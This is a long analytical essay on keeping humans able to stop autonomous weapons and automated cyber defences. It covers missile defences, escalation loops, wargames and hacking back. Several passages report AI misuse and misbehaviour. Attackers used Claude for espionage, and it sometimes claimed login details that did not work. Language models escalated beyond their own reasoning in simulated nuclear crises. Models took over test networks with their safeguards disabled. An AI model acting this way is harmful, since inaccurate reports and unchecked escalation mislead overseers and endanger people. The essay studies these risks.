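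Destroying a launcher that is about to fire protects the same city as shooting down its missile in flight, and a commander could fairly call both defence. But a launcher has a crew and is much harder to recognise than a missile in the air. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces reported destroying about 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. A study commissioned by the US Air Force later concluded that most of these were probably decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same on infrared sensors and radar.

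A strike on a launcher also usually allows more time than an interception. Suppose a launcher's crew needs five minutes to raise and fire a missile, and a loitering munition is circling 10 km away. At 50 m/s, the munition takes 200 seconds to get there. If a person has to approve the strike before the munition sets off, they have 100 seconds to decide. If it sets off at once and a person can call it off in flight, they have nearly 200. The best way to save time here is to send the munition at once and let a person veto the strike until shortly before impact.

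Brazil identified a related gap. If a person orders a munition to attack one specific launcher, the munition falls outside the characterisation, even though it might then search for hours while the surroundings change. Brazil proposed that the exception apply only when the person also chooses the time and circumstances of the attack, and Switzerland supported this. The amendment is good because a decision about a target made hours before the attack is not much better than no decision.

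A defensive weapon can also support an attack. An anti-aircraft gun travelling with a tank column fires at the same drones, with the same few seconds to react, as one guarding a barracks, but the column's attack may depend on it. In October 1973, Egypt crossed the Suez Canal under the cover of its air-defence missiles. When its tanks advanced beyond that cover eight days later, it lost more than 200 of them in a day, partly to Israeli aircraft.

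A rule based on purpose would have to classify the gun as offensive or defensive according to what the tanks were doing, and the classification might change when they halted for the night. The gunners need to react just as fast in either case, but an advance changes the gun's surroundings. A gun that may fire at anything within 5 km covers about 79 km² if it stays put. If it advances 40 km in a straight line, it covers about 480 km² along the way, six times as much, and someone has to know about the aircraft, villages and friendly troops in all of it.

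The December draft doesn't specify whether its "defined perimeter" may move with the weapon. If it may, the perimeter restricts a vehicle much less than a base. It would be better to require commanders to reset the limits whenever the weapon moves into a new area, and to keep the crew able to suspend fire between resets. Applying this rule wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the weapon was attacking or defending.

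All three owners could honestly call their weapon defensive, but a person should normally approve the sentry gun's shots, be able to recall the munition in flight, and be able to suspend the anti-aircraft gun. A negotiator could base these requirements on the type of target, the time available and the area covered, though an enemy can check only some of those factors from outside.

### Two more years

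At their Review Conference of 16–21 November 2026, the convention's parties gave the expert group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, Anews reports. In 2028, the group is expected to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. States could still agree on a text that recommends that humans be able to stop these weapons but doesn't legally require it.

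The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately, according to a second Anews report. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries supporting a treaty at the conference. The United States and Russia were reportedly among the major military powers that opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules, and because decisions required consensus, their opposition was enough to block it.

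Supporters could take the issue to the UN General Assembly instead. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could start negotiations on a treaty that strictly requires humans to be able to stop these weapons. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the states that own many of the world's missile defences might not join.

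The exemption for defence could also return in the Geneva negotiations. The December draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and at the August session several delegations argued for keeping that option open in future negotiations. A government that wants missile defences excluded can propose it again in 2027, and under the consensus rule it can block agreement on anything else until the others accept.

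## When automated defences meet automated attackers

The UN draft sets conditions for each weapon separately. Two weapons that both meet those conditions could still trigger each other, because each reacts to the other.

Suppose two rival navies have ships 20 km apart during a crisis, and neither wants a war. Each ship has an automated system that answers every missile by firing two of its own at the ship that launched it. An exchange could start like this:

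1. Sunlight glints off the sea near ship B. Ship A's computer classifies the glint as a missile launch, and A fires two missiles at B.
2. B's radar detects two real missiles. B's computer has no information about the glint, so it treats them as an attack, and B fires four back.
3. A's radar detects the four missiles, which seem to confirm the first alarm, and A fires eight.
4. The ships go on replying to each other until someone stops them or they run out of missiles.

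If each reply takes five seconds, the ships launch 126 missiles in the first 25 seconds. At that point the first two, flying at 300 m/s, are still more than 12 km from B.

The numbers are invented, but the glint comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017), which argues that a sudden enemy move or a simple malfunction could also trigger an exchange. After the first mistake, both computers correctly detect real missiles, so more accurate sensors would make an exchange less likely to start but wouldn't stop one already under way.

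If system A fires *a* shots for each one it detects, and system B fires *b*, then one shot leads to *a* × *b* shots once both sides have replied. The exchange grows if that product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Altmann and Sauer describe a harmless case from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, while the other set its price at 1.27 times its rival's. Neither program was broken, but together they raised the price by about 27% each time both had updated. The rise ended when one of the sellers intervened. One was enough because the price could keep rising only while both programs kept responding to each other.

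### Weapons that fire back

If a Phalanx gun mistakes a glint for a missile, it fires and its rounds fall into the sea. A ship 20 km away has nothing to shoot down, so two Phalanx guns can't trigger each other at that distance.

Long-range interceptors are less clear-cut. If A launches one towards B, B's computer may misclassify it as an attack and launch its own interceptor. But both sides would be aiming at missiles in the air, not at ships, so an interceptor's predicted path probably wouldn't lead to the other ship. A test of that path, like the one Phalanx uses, would usually end the exchange.

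A weapon that fires back at the source creates a cycle of retaliation, because its return fire is a real attack that the other side has good reason to answer. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire, which blurs the line between defence and offence. Armies have a sensible reason to want this capability, since a battery that only intercepts will eventually run out of interceptors if the launcher keeps firing.

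But return fire rarely has to be as fast as interception. While the interceptors protect the ship, an officer can decide whether to fire at the other ship. If that takes a minute, A will still not have fired at B when the automatic exchange would have put 126 missiles in the air. So return fire should normally require a person's approval, even on a ship whose gun intercepts missiles without it.

### The fear of losing at machine speed

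The danger is a "flash war", in which each side's machines respond to the other's too quickly for people to intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's original directive, compares this to a 2010 stock market crash that trading programs made worse. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts the comparison, which comes from Scharre's book *Army of None*.

Altmann and Sauer add that nobody can test such an encounter beforehand. During the Cold War, early-warning systems reported sunlight reflected off clouds as a nuclear attack, and someone once accidentally loaded a training tape into the American system. People had between ten minutes and several hours to check, and each time they found the mistake. Swarms of armed drones deployed close to each other might leave people only a fraction of a second to check. Altmann and Sauer conclude that states should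 ban autonomous weapons.

Their argument applies less well to the missile defences in service today, which they class as "automatic", as Human Rights Watch did in 2012. They also accept that there is no danger of runaway escalation when only one side has autonomous weapons.

Horowitz separates the speed of autonomous weapons from the loss of human control over them. In his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", the subject of the talk *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he imagined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with such weapons. As Keating describes it, President Kennedy could have programmed the American ships blockading Cuba to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to get through. This might have deterred the Soviets, because they would have known that Kennedy couldn't lose his nerve at the last minute. But he would also have given up the chance to change his mind about an ambiguous incident.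 Horowitz thinks militaries value control in a crisis very highly, so they have a strong reason not to give it up.

Fast autonomous weapons can also do harm before they fire. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can help a country win a war faster but also lose one faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that leaders who fear a very quick defeat may adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as letting commanders launch without asking first. Being able to suspend their own weapons doesn't remove this fear, because it is the enemy's weapons they fear.

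Horowitz gives equal space to the opposing arguments that militaries test their weapons and want them to work, and that software that detects a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. He says there is no empirical evidence yet to settle the question. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise complains of "a great deal of hype" about how far military AI will change deterrence.

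A reliable defence may reduce the pressure to strike first. Suppose a captain faces a suspicious ship that could fire four missiles at her. If her defences have a 50% chance of stopping each missile, at least one will get through 94% of the time, so she may feel she has to shoot first. If they have a 95% chance, at least one will get through only about 19% of the time, so she can more safely wait to see whether the other captain means any harm.

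But a good defence can also make a country more willing to attack, because it expects to stop most of the retaliation. Altmann and Sauer list missile defence among the developments that threatened stability in the Cold War, and the superpowers eventually agreed to limit it. This worry applies to defences meant to protect a whole country, such as Golden Dome, but hardly to a gun that defends 7 km² of sea.

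### What happened in the wargames

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players fought a conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players hadn't intended.

The players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This is worrying because a government that puts its weapons on automatic to look determined makes an accident more likely. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

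The game shows one way escalation could happen, but not how likely it is. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends more games. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes what wargames produce as "human data". The designers of a game have to decide how its machines behave, so wargames are better evidence about how people behave around autonomous weapons than about how two real weapons would interact.

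Keating played in a more recent game, which Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. His team advised China's president during a standoff over Taiwan. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the region, but it had reached only 95% accuracy in tests. If that meant one wrong classification in twenty, the system would make mistakes constantly in busy waters.

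The team switched the system on but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later in the story, it malfunctioned, fired on an American ship without one and killed some of the people aboard. American ships then began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the two countries came close to war.

The misfire was scripted, so it is not evidence that such a system would misfire. It does illustrate that a setting requiring human approval gives no protection against a malfunction that bypasses it. A physical switch that cuts the firing circuit would be safer. The players' choices are more informative. Keating reports that every group kept the system in the mode that required human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. However, the players were in a conference room and faced no physical threat.

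In another experiment, published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play national leaders in 21 simulated crises. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that in 86% of the games, a model took an action that went further than its own reasoning supported. According to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, one model was fairly restrained with unlimited time but escalated sharply under a deadline. These results have little bearing on a ship's gun, which follows much simpler rules, but they would matter if officers asked a language model whether to fire back and gave it thirty seconds to answer.

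### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The crash that Scharre cites took place on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the official findings of its own staff, who regulate futures, and staff of the SEC, who regulate shares.

Much of the trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund was using a program to sell a very large number of these contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then resold them. Their trades raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

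For the next minute and a half, these traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves because hardly anyone else was buying. In one 14-second stretch, the regulators found, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

At 2:45:28 p.m., just after the E-mini price reached its lowest point of the day, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but not complete trades. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that after the halt, selling pressure eased, buying interest grew and the price began to recover.

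The halt worked even though the fund's program, which had done much to cause the fall, kept selling until 2:51. Five seconds is very little time for people to think, so much of the benefit probably came from other programs placing new orders.

The rebound began at the halt, according to the regulators' slides (SEC, 2010), and that timing is fairly good evidence that the halt helped. But this is one case, and buyers might have returned anyway once they noticed how low the price was. The halt also didn't cover individual shares, and the regulators counted more than 20,000 trades in them at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. An advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

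### When nobody can halt both sides

In his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, CFTC commissioner Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give fast markets time to restore order. An exchange can impose such a mechanism on everyone at once, but Altmann and Sauer point out that there is no such authority over states.

Two other differences matter just as much. The exchanges cancelled those 20,000 absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. A trader also loses little by waiting five seconds, while a crew that waits that long may be killed.

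Still, one side can break the loop by itself, as the bookseller did. If ship A stops firing back, ship B soon has nothing new to respond to, and the exchange ends once the missiles already in the air have hit or missed. Ship A still needs its interceptors to stop those missiles, so its crew should have separate controls for return fire and interception. Return fire could also stop automatically after the first salvo until an officer restarts it.

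If B knows that A's return fire always stops for 30 seconds after the first salvo, B could attack during the gap. But A's interceptors would still be working, and A could fire back when the pause ended, so B would gain little unless it could destroy A's launchers within those 30 seconds. B would have far more reason to attack during a pause that also switched off A's interceptors.

Rivals could also agree on some precautions before a crisis. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid incidents at sea. It would give countries a forum for sharing information about the AI systems they deploy. Navies might go further and agree to keep automatic return fire switched off within 50 km of each other. Both sides would benefit, even if they were enemies, as long as both wanted to avoid an accidental war.

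But neither side could check the other's settings. Altmann and Sauer suggest that states install tamper-resistant recorders in their weapons, so that investigators could later find out whether a person or a computer had decided to fire. The records might discourage cheating, but investigators would read them too late to stop an exchange of fire. Altmann and Sauer also doubt that states would agree to keep their autonomous weapons away from each other, because the states would lose too much military capability.

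Slower military operations already have points at which someone can stop and check. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) write that the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East last spring, acting on an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely. They found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. No automated weapon was involved, and the ship wasn't attacking anyone, so the officials lost nothing by checking. An officer who has to approve return fire has less time but can also check whether the information is correct.

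### Fooling the sensors

An enemy can deliberately cause the kind of sensor error that sunlight causes by accident. Kallenborn, who studies autonomous weapons, points out in *Swords and Shields* that a few stickers on a stop sign have misled a self-driving car. He expects military systems to be harder to fool because they should combine several sensors, but he warns that in the extreme case, deception could make a weapon fire on its own side.

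The damage deception can do depends on what the weapon shoots at. If an enemy makes a false missile appear on a ship's radar, the ship's gun wastes ammunition. This can be serious, since a real missile may follow, but it hurts nobody directly. If the ship also fires back automatically at the apparent source, the enemy can choose who gets hit. An armed group that wanted two countries to fight could make an attack appear to come from one of them. This is another reason to require human approval for return fire.

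Combining sensors helps more against accidental errors than against deception. Suppose a radar and an infrared camera each give a false alarm once in every thousand observations. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm together only once in a million. But an enemy who knows about both sensors will try to fool them at the same time, so their errors can't be assumed to be independent and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

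People are easy to fool too. In June 1982, Israel flew decoy drones towards Syrian air-defence batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the decoys, which revealed where the batteries were and used up missiles. Israeli forces then destroyed most of the batteries. As with accidents, a supervisor helps only if they have information from another source, such as another ship on the far side of the supposed attacker.

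Kallenborn thinks unreliable sensors may favour defenders, who can control the area they defend and arrange it to confuse an attacker's machines. That is plausible for an army defending its own territory, but less so for a ship, which can't rearrange the sea around it.

### Drones against drones in Ukraine

Drones already intercept other drones in Ukraine. Russia launches long-range Shahed-type attack drones, sometimes hundreds in a night, which fly at roughly 180 km/h towards targets set before launch. Since 2025, Ukraine has used large numbers of small interceptor drones against them. Many cost only a few thousand dollars, and the fastest exceed 300 km/h.

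Usually, radar finds the attack drone, a crew launches an interceptor, and a pilot steers it by video. Some models have software that tracks a target the pilot has picked and flies the last stretch on its own. Merops, an American-made system in use there, can reportedly continue by itself when jamming cuts the link. A person usually still chooses the target, but software increasingly guides the interceptor into it. Reliable figures on how often this happens are hard to find.

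These engagements are slow compared with a ship's last seconds of defence. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h takes about two and a half minutes to catch a Shahed from 5 km behind. If they fly straight at each other from the same distance, they meet in under 40 seconds. During most of the approach, the pilot can turn the interceptor away if the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft. If the software takes control 500 metres behind the target, about 15 seconds remain, and the pilot can use them only if the link still works and the software accepts a cancellation.

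This fighting is not evidence that machines escalate by themselves. The interceptor attacks only the incoming drone, and no automatic system fires back at the drone's launch site. Russia and Ukraine were also already at war, so a mistaken interception couldn't start one. Future interceptors may search for targets without a pilot, and one that lost its link to its operators would need to stop automatically.

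## Automated defence against cyber attacks

A computer attack can spread around the world in the minute or two an interceptor drone takes to reach its target. A program that blocks the wrong traffic can also unblock it a moment later, whereas a shot can't be undone. These differences make the case for letting machines act alone stronger in cyber defence than in missile defence, at least while the machines act only on the defender's own network.

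### How fast the attacks are

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The Slammer worm, which infected computers running a Microsoft database program, began to spread shortly before 05:30 universal time on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 of them. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, and airlines cancelled flights.

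At that rate, the number of infected machines would grow about 130-fold in the minute an engineer took to confirm an alarm. Many sites blocked the worm's messages within an hour, which is quick for people, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

People had also had six months to prevent the problem by installing a fix that Microsoft had released the previous July. Organisations now have less time. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.

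Slammer needed only one message to infect a machine, but stealing data takes many more steps, even when an AI does most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

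But in one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and its human operators then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The attackers had good reason to check, since Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. The defenders would have had hours to respond if they had noticed the intrusion when it began. These figures come from Anthropic, which could see only what the attackers did with its model.

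The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how AI models perform as attackers. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the two newest models had exceeded that trend. AISI measures length by how long a task takes a human expert, so the trend doesn't show how quickly models attack. But Digital Today reports that, in one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering problem that could take an expert about 12 hours.

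Complete break-ins still take much longer. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The median times were 15.4 hours for the newer model and 42.6 hours for the older one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the newer model, which may be the time of its fastest run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show whether an alert security team could have stopped the models.

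Fifteen hours is plenty of time for people to act, but only if they are warned early. Decoys, such as fake login details that no honest user would try, can provide that warning without harming anyone. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that 21 AI models fell for such decoys 78.5% of the time in tests by the security firm Horizon3, compared with 37% for human hackers. Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the subject, and attackers will probably train their models to avoid decoys. The same article cites a Microsoft finding that AI has cut the time for some steps, such as moving deeper into a network, from days to minutes. Defenders who are first warned at that stage may have only minutes to respond.

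### Five defensive actions

A defender's possible responses range from ignoring a message to wrecking someone else's computer. The table lists five responses, from the easiest to undo to the hardest. Its last column assumes that an armed conflict is under way, since IHL wouldn't otherwise apply.

| Action | Can the defender undo it? | Who else might it harm? | Is it an "attack" under IHL? |
|---|---|---|---|
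| Block traffic | Yes, within seconds | Honest users who send similar traffic | No |
| Isolate one of the defender's own machines | Usually within minutes | People who depend on that machine | No |
| Shut down one of the defender's own services | Yes, but restarting may take hours | Everyone who uses the service | No |
| Disable the attacker's server | Sometimes, but someone else may have to restart it | The server's real owner and its other users | Disputed |
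| Damage the attacker's server | Often not | The same people, and anyone who relies on equipment it runs | Yes, if it is likely to cause physical damage or injury |

Even blocking an attack can do more harm than the attack. The Slammer worm's messages were easy to block because they used a channel that little else on the internet needed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) warned that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, filtering it could have been more disruptive than the worm itself.

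The first three actions affect only the defender's own equipment or the traffic coming into it. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", so a state that switches off its own server isn't attacking anyone, even if its own citizens suffer. IHL's duty to suspend an attack therefore doesn't apply, and any duty to keep a human able to stop the program has to come from elsewhere, such as national law or prudence.

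The last two actions reach into computers that belong to other people. The main guide to the law here is the non-binding *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It defines a cyber attack as an operation, offensive or defensive, that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it counts as an attack. The ICRC thinks it does. If the ICRC is right, a program that automatically disables enemy servers during a war is subject to the same rules on targets and precautions as a missile battery.

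Disabling a server can also harm many bystanders. In 2014, Microsoft got a court order to take control of internet addresses that criminals were using to run malicious software. The addresses belonged to No-IP, a company with many honest customers, and large numbers of them lost their connections. Microsoft gave the addresses back within days. People planned this operation and a judge approved it, so a program acting within seconds could easily do more harm.

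### Limits set beforehand

The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that cyber defence can also be too slow if a person must approve each step, and that rules should distinguish reversible from irreversible actions.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that an accountable person set an "action envelope", a list of the actions a machine may take alone and the limits on them. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine takes these actions at full speed, but a supervisor can veto them or halt the machine, and people check a sample afterwards. The machine may not take any other action without human approval, even if there is no time to get it. It may never change the envelope.

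This combines advance limits with supervision, much like the settings a captain enters before putting a ship's gun on automatic, but it also requires that the action be reversible. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of his five criteria. The others are how much harm a mistake could do, whether a person has time to review the action, whether something independent can check the machine's judgement, and whether an enemy can influence the information the machine acts on.

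Under Ghanem's rule, a program may block a suspicious source by itself if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a working server by itself only if the organisation has an automatic way to restore the server and has tested it. Otherwise, a person must approve the isolation. Ghanem's paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment, so there is no measurement yet of how well these limits work.

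The requirement to test the restoration matters because suspending a faulty system may not undo its effects. In July 2024, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's protective software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and some hospitals postponed operations.

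### A hospital cut off by mistake

Suppose a hospital's defensive software monitors 2,000 devices. At three in the morning, a scheduled software update causes one server to start sending files to hundreds of other machines. The defensive software misidentifies this as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and cuts every clinical computer off from the network.

The computers are unharmed, and a technician can reconnect them with one command. If she is at her desk and needs three minutes to recognise the update and two to restore the connections, the hospital is offline for five minutes. If she is asleep at home and nobody else has the authority to reconnect them, it could be offline for two hours.

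Reconnecting the network doesn't undo any harm done to patients while it was disconnected. Doctors may have delayed treating a stroke while they waited for a brain scan, or given a drug without seeing a record of the patient's allergy. So whoever sets the limits should ask how long each ward can safely work without a given machine, as well as how long the machine takes to restart.

Failing to act on a real attack could be worse than acting on a false alarm. If the number of infected machines doubled every minute, one infected machine would become about 1,000 in ten minutes, or half the hospital's machines. Rebuilding them could take weeks. A rule that made the program wait for the sleeping technician would probably lead to more deaths over time than one that let it act.

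The hospital has options between waiting and cutting everything off. The program could isolate the suspicious server at once, since losing one server for five minutes would do little harm if another can take over its work. It could also block the hospital's connection to the internet while leaving the wards connected to the laboratory. But it should need a person's approval to cut off the whole clinical network, and it should never disconnect a device that keeps someone alive. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the British government's cyber security agency similarly tells organisations to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

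An automatic expiry would help if nobody was on duty, because the isolation would end by itself after, say, five minutes. However, an attacker who understood the program could trigger it repeatedly. If each false alarm took the hospital offline for five minutes and the attacker waited one minute between them, the hospital would be offline for five-sixths of the night without the attacker having to break into anything. A cap of two isolations an hour would limit this. After reaching the cap, the program could restore the connections, block only individual sources and wake the technician.

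The timer can't replace the technician, though. If the alarm is real, the timer may reconnect the infected server while she is still finding out what is wrong, so she must be able to extend the isolation as well as end it.

### Defences without a live override

In October 2026, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, tried to put a number on human control. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that a state deploys and that chooses its own targets and actions without a person approving each one. They score it from 0 to 1 on five questions: how well the state understands it (*U*), can predict it (*P*) and can override it in real time (*O*), how much time there is before an action becomes irreversible (*T*), and whether outsiders can audit it afterwards (*A*). The total is a weighted average:

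control = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The override has the largest weight because both the European Union's AI Act and the ICRC emphasise the ability to stop a system.

The score that a weapon needs depends on what it might hit. If π is the chance that its most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, the threshold is:

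threshold = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

With *R* set at 15, this gives 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues say they chose the weights and the value of *R* for illustration, and no court has adopted them.

They scored eleven real offensive operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states. All eleven failed, with scores from 0.19 to 0.66. The only system that passed was a hypothetical defensive one, which scored 0.91. They had looked for a real example, but in every government defence they found, an analyst still had authority over each action. So they imagined a system with a public legal review, a log of its actions, a kill switch, and a ban on disrupting or destroying anything outside the state's own networks.

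Even this system passes only on the authors' own scores. They also had three separate copies of a language model score it, and all three scores were between 0.80 and 0.82, below the 0.875 threshold. The authors call its success the weakest claim in their paper. The result is reasonable evidence that past attacks were poorly controlled, but it is no evidence of how a real automated defence performs.

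Nayak and colleagues also write that autonomous defences are often designed without a live override, because their value lies in acting at machine speed. Under their formula, the hypothetical system would fall from 0.91 to 0.625 without its kill switch. Even with perfect marks on everything else, a system with no override would get 0.70, well short of 0.875.

The paper describes two possible responses to the low score but doesn't choose between them. One is to accept the score as deserved, since nobody can stop such a system when it misfires. The other is to set a separate standard for defence, which would give less weight to the override and more to prediction and auditing.

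For most automated cyber defences, letting humans suspend the system is better than relying on an audit afterwards. A stop control doesn't slow down a program unless someone uses it, and the same is true of a ship's gun. An audit can establish why a hospital lost its network, but only after patients have been harmed.

If states did want a separate standard, reversibility would be a better substitute for the override than auditing. The formula gives reversibility little weight. A program that can only block traffic for five minutes at a time loses as many points for lacking an override as one that can wipe a foreign server, even though a mistaken block ends on its own. A short expiry might well be enough to replace the override in the first program, but no amount of record-keeping could replace it in the second.

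### Firing back at the wrong computer

In an interview that *Wired* published in August 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind. He said that it would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack and block it automatically, and that it could also strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers can disguise their location, so someone in China might make an attack look Russian, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. The NSA didn't confirm his account, and the public doesn't know whether anyone built the part that strikes back.

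Snowden's objection is sound even if he was wrong about the programme. Most attackers use hijacked computers, so the machine sending the hostile traffic usually belongs to another victim. Slammer is an extreme example. Moore and colleagues traced about 43% of the infected machines they recorded to the United States. If an American system had automatically disabled every computer that sent it the worm, more than two in five of those computers might have been American.

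Finding out who is responsible for a cyber attack can take months or years. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues that pointed to North Korean hackers. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over that and other attacks in October 2020, more than two and a half years later. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the extent of the campaign, although the attackers were using accounts on its own service. A program that fires back within a second can identify the computer that sent the traffic, but it can hardly ever identify who was behind it.

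The *Tallinn Manual* sets out two justifications that a state might give for hacking back in peacetime, and each requires something that a program would struggle to establish:

- **Countermeasures** are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take against another state to make it stop breaking international law. The other state must actually be responsible. A state that retaliates against the wrong one can't excuse itself by saying that it made an honest mistake. The response must also be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
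- **Necessity** doesn't require the state to know who is responsible, so it fits an attack of unknown origin better. But the attack must put an essential interest in grave and imminent danger, the response must be the only way to protect it, and the response must not seriously harm the essential interests of other states. (This is a different principle from military necessity in IHL.)

The plea of necessity covers hacking back only when nothing else would protect the essential interest, so it fails if blocking the traffic or disconnecting the target would work. An automated defence would therefore have to try these reversible measures first. By the time they had failed, a person would often have had a chance to look at the problem.

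One fairly strong argument for automatic counter-attack is that a large enough flood of traffic can fill the victim's internet connection, so blocking it at the victim's end achieves nothing. Internet providers can usually filter such a flood before it arrives, but perhaps not always in time. A state could prepare by having a person investigate a particular server, including who owns it and who else uses it, and then authorising a program to disable the server if it starts directing an attack. This is much safer than letting the program pick a target from the traffic it receives, but the authorisation should expire, because a hospital might be using the same server a month later.

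Otherwise, a program should block the attack at once and leave the decision to strike back to a person. Leaving that decision to a person would also prevent two automated defences from triggering counterattacks from each other, as could happen between ships that return fire automatically.

### What carries over to missiles and guns

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover cyber capabilities, but some of the same principles work for both weapons and cyber defences. Defenders can set limits before an attack, let the machine act within them, and ensure that a person can suspend it. They can also separate stopping an attack, whether by missiles or malicious traffic, from striking its source. In both cases, an enemy may try to trigger the defence or its automatic stop.

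An error rate that is tolerable in an automated cyber defence can be intolerable in an autonomous weapon. Suppose a program blocks 1,000 sources a day, each for five minutes, and is wrong about 1% of them. Ten honest users lose their connections for five minutes. An air-defence battery that was wrong about 1% of 1,000 engagements would shoot down ten friendly aircraft. Engineers can release a cyber defence with that error rate and improve it from its mistakes, but nobody could responsibly field an air-defence battery that way.

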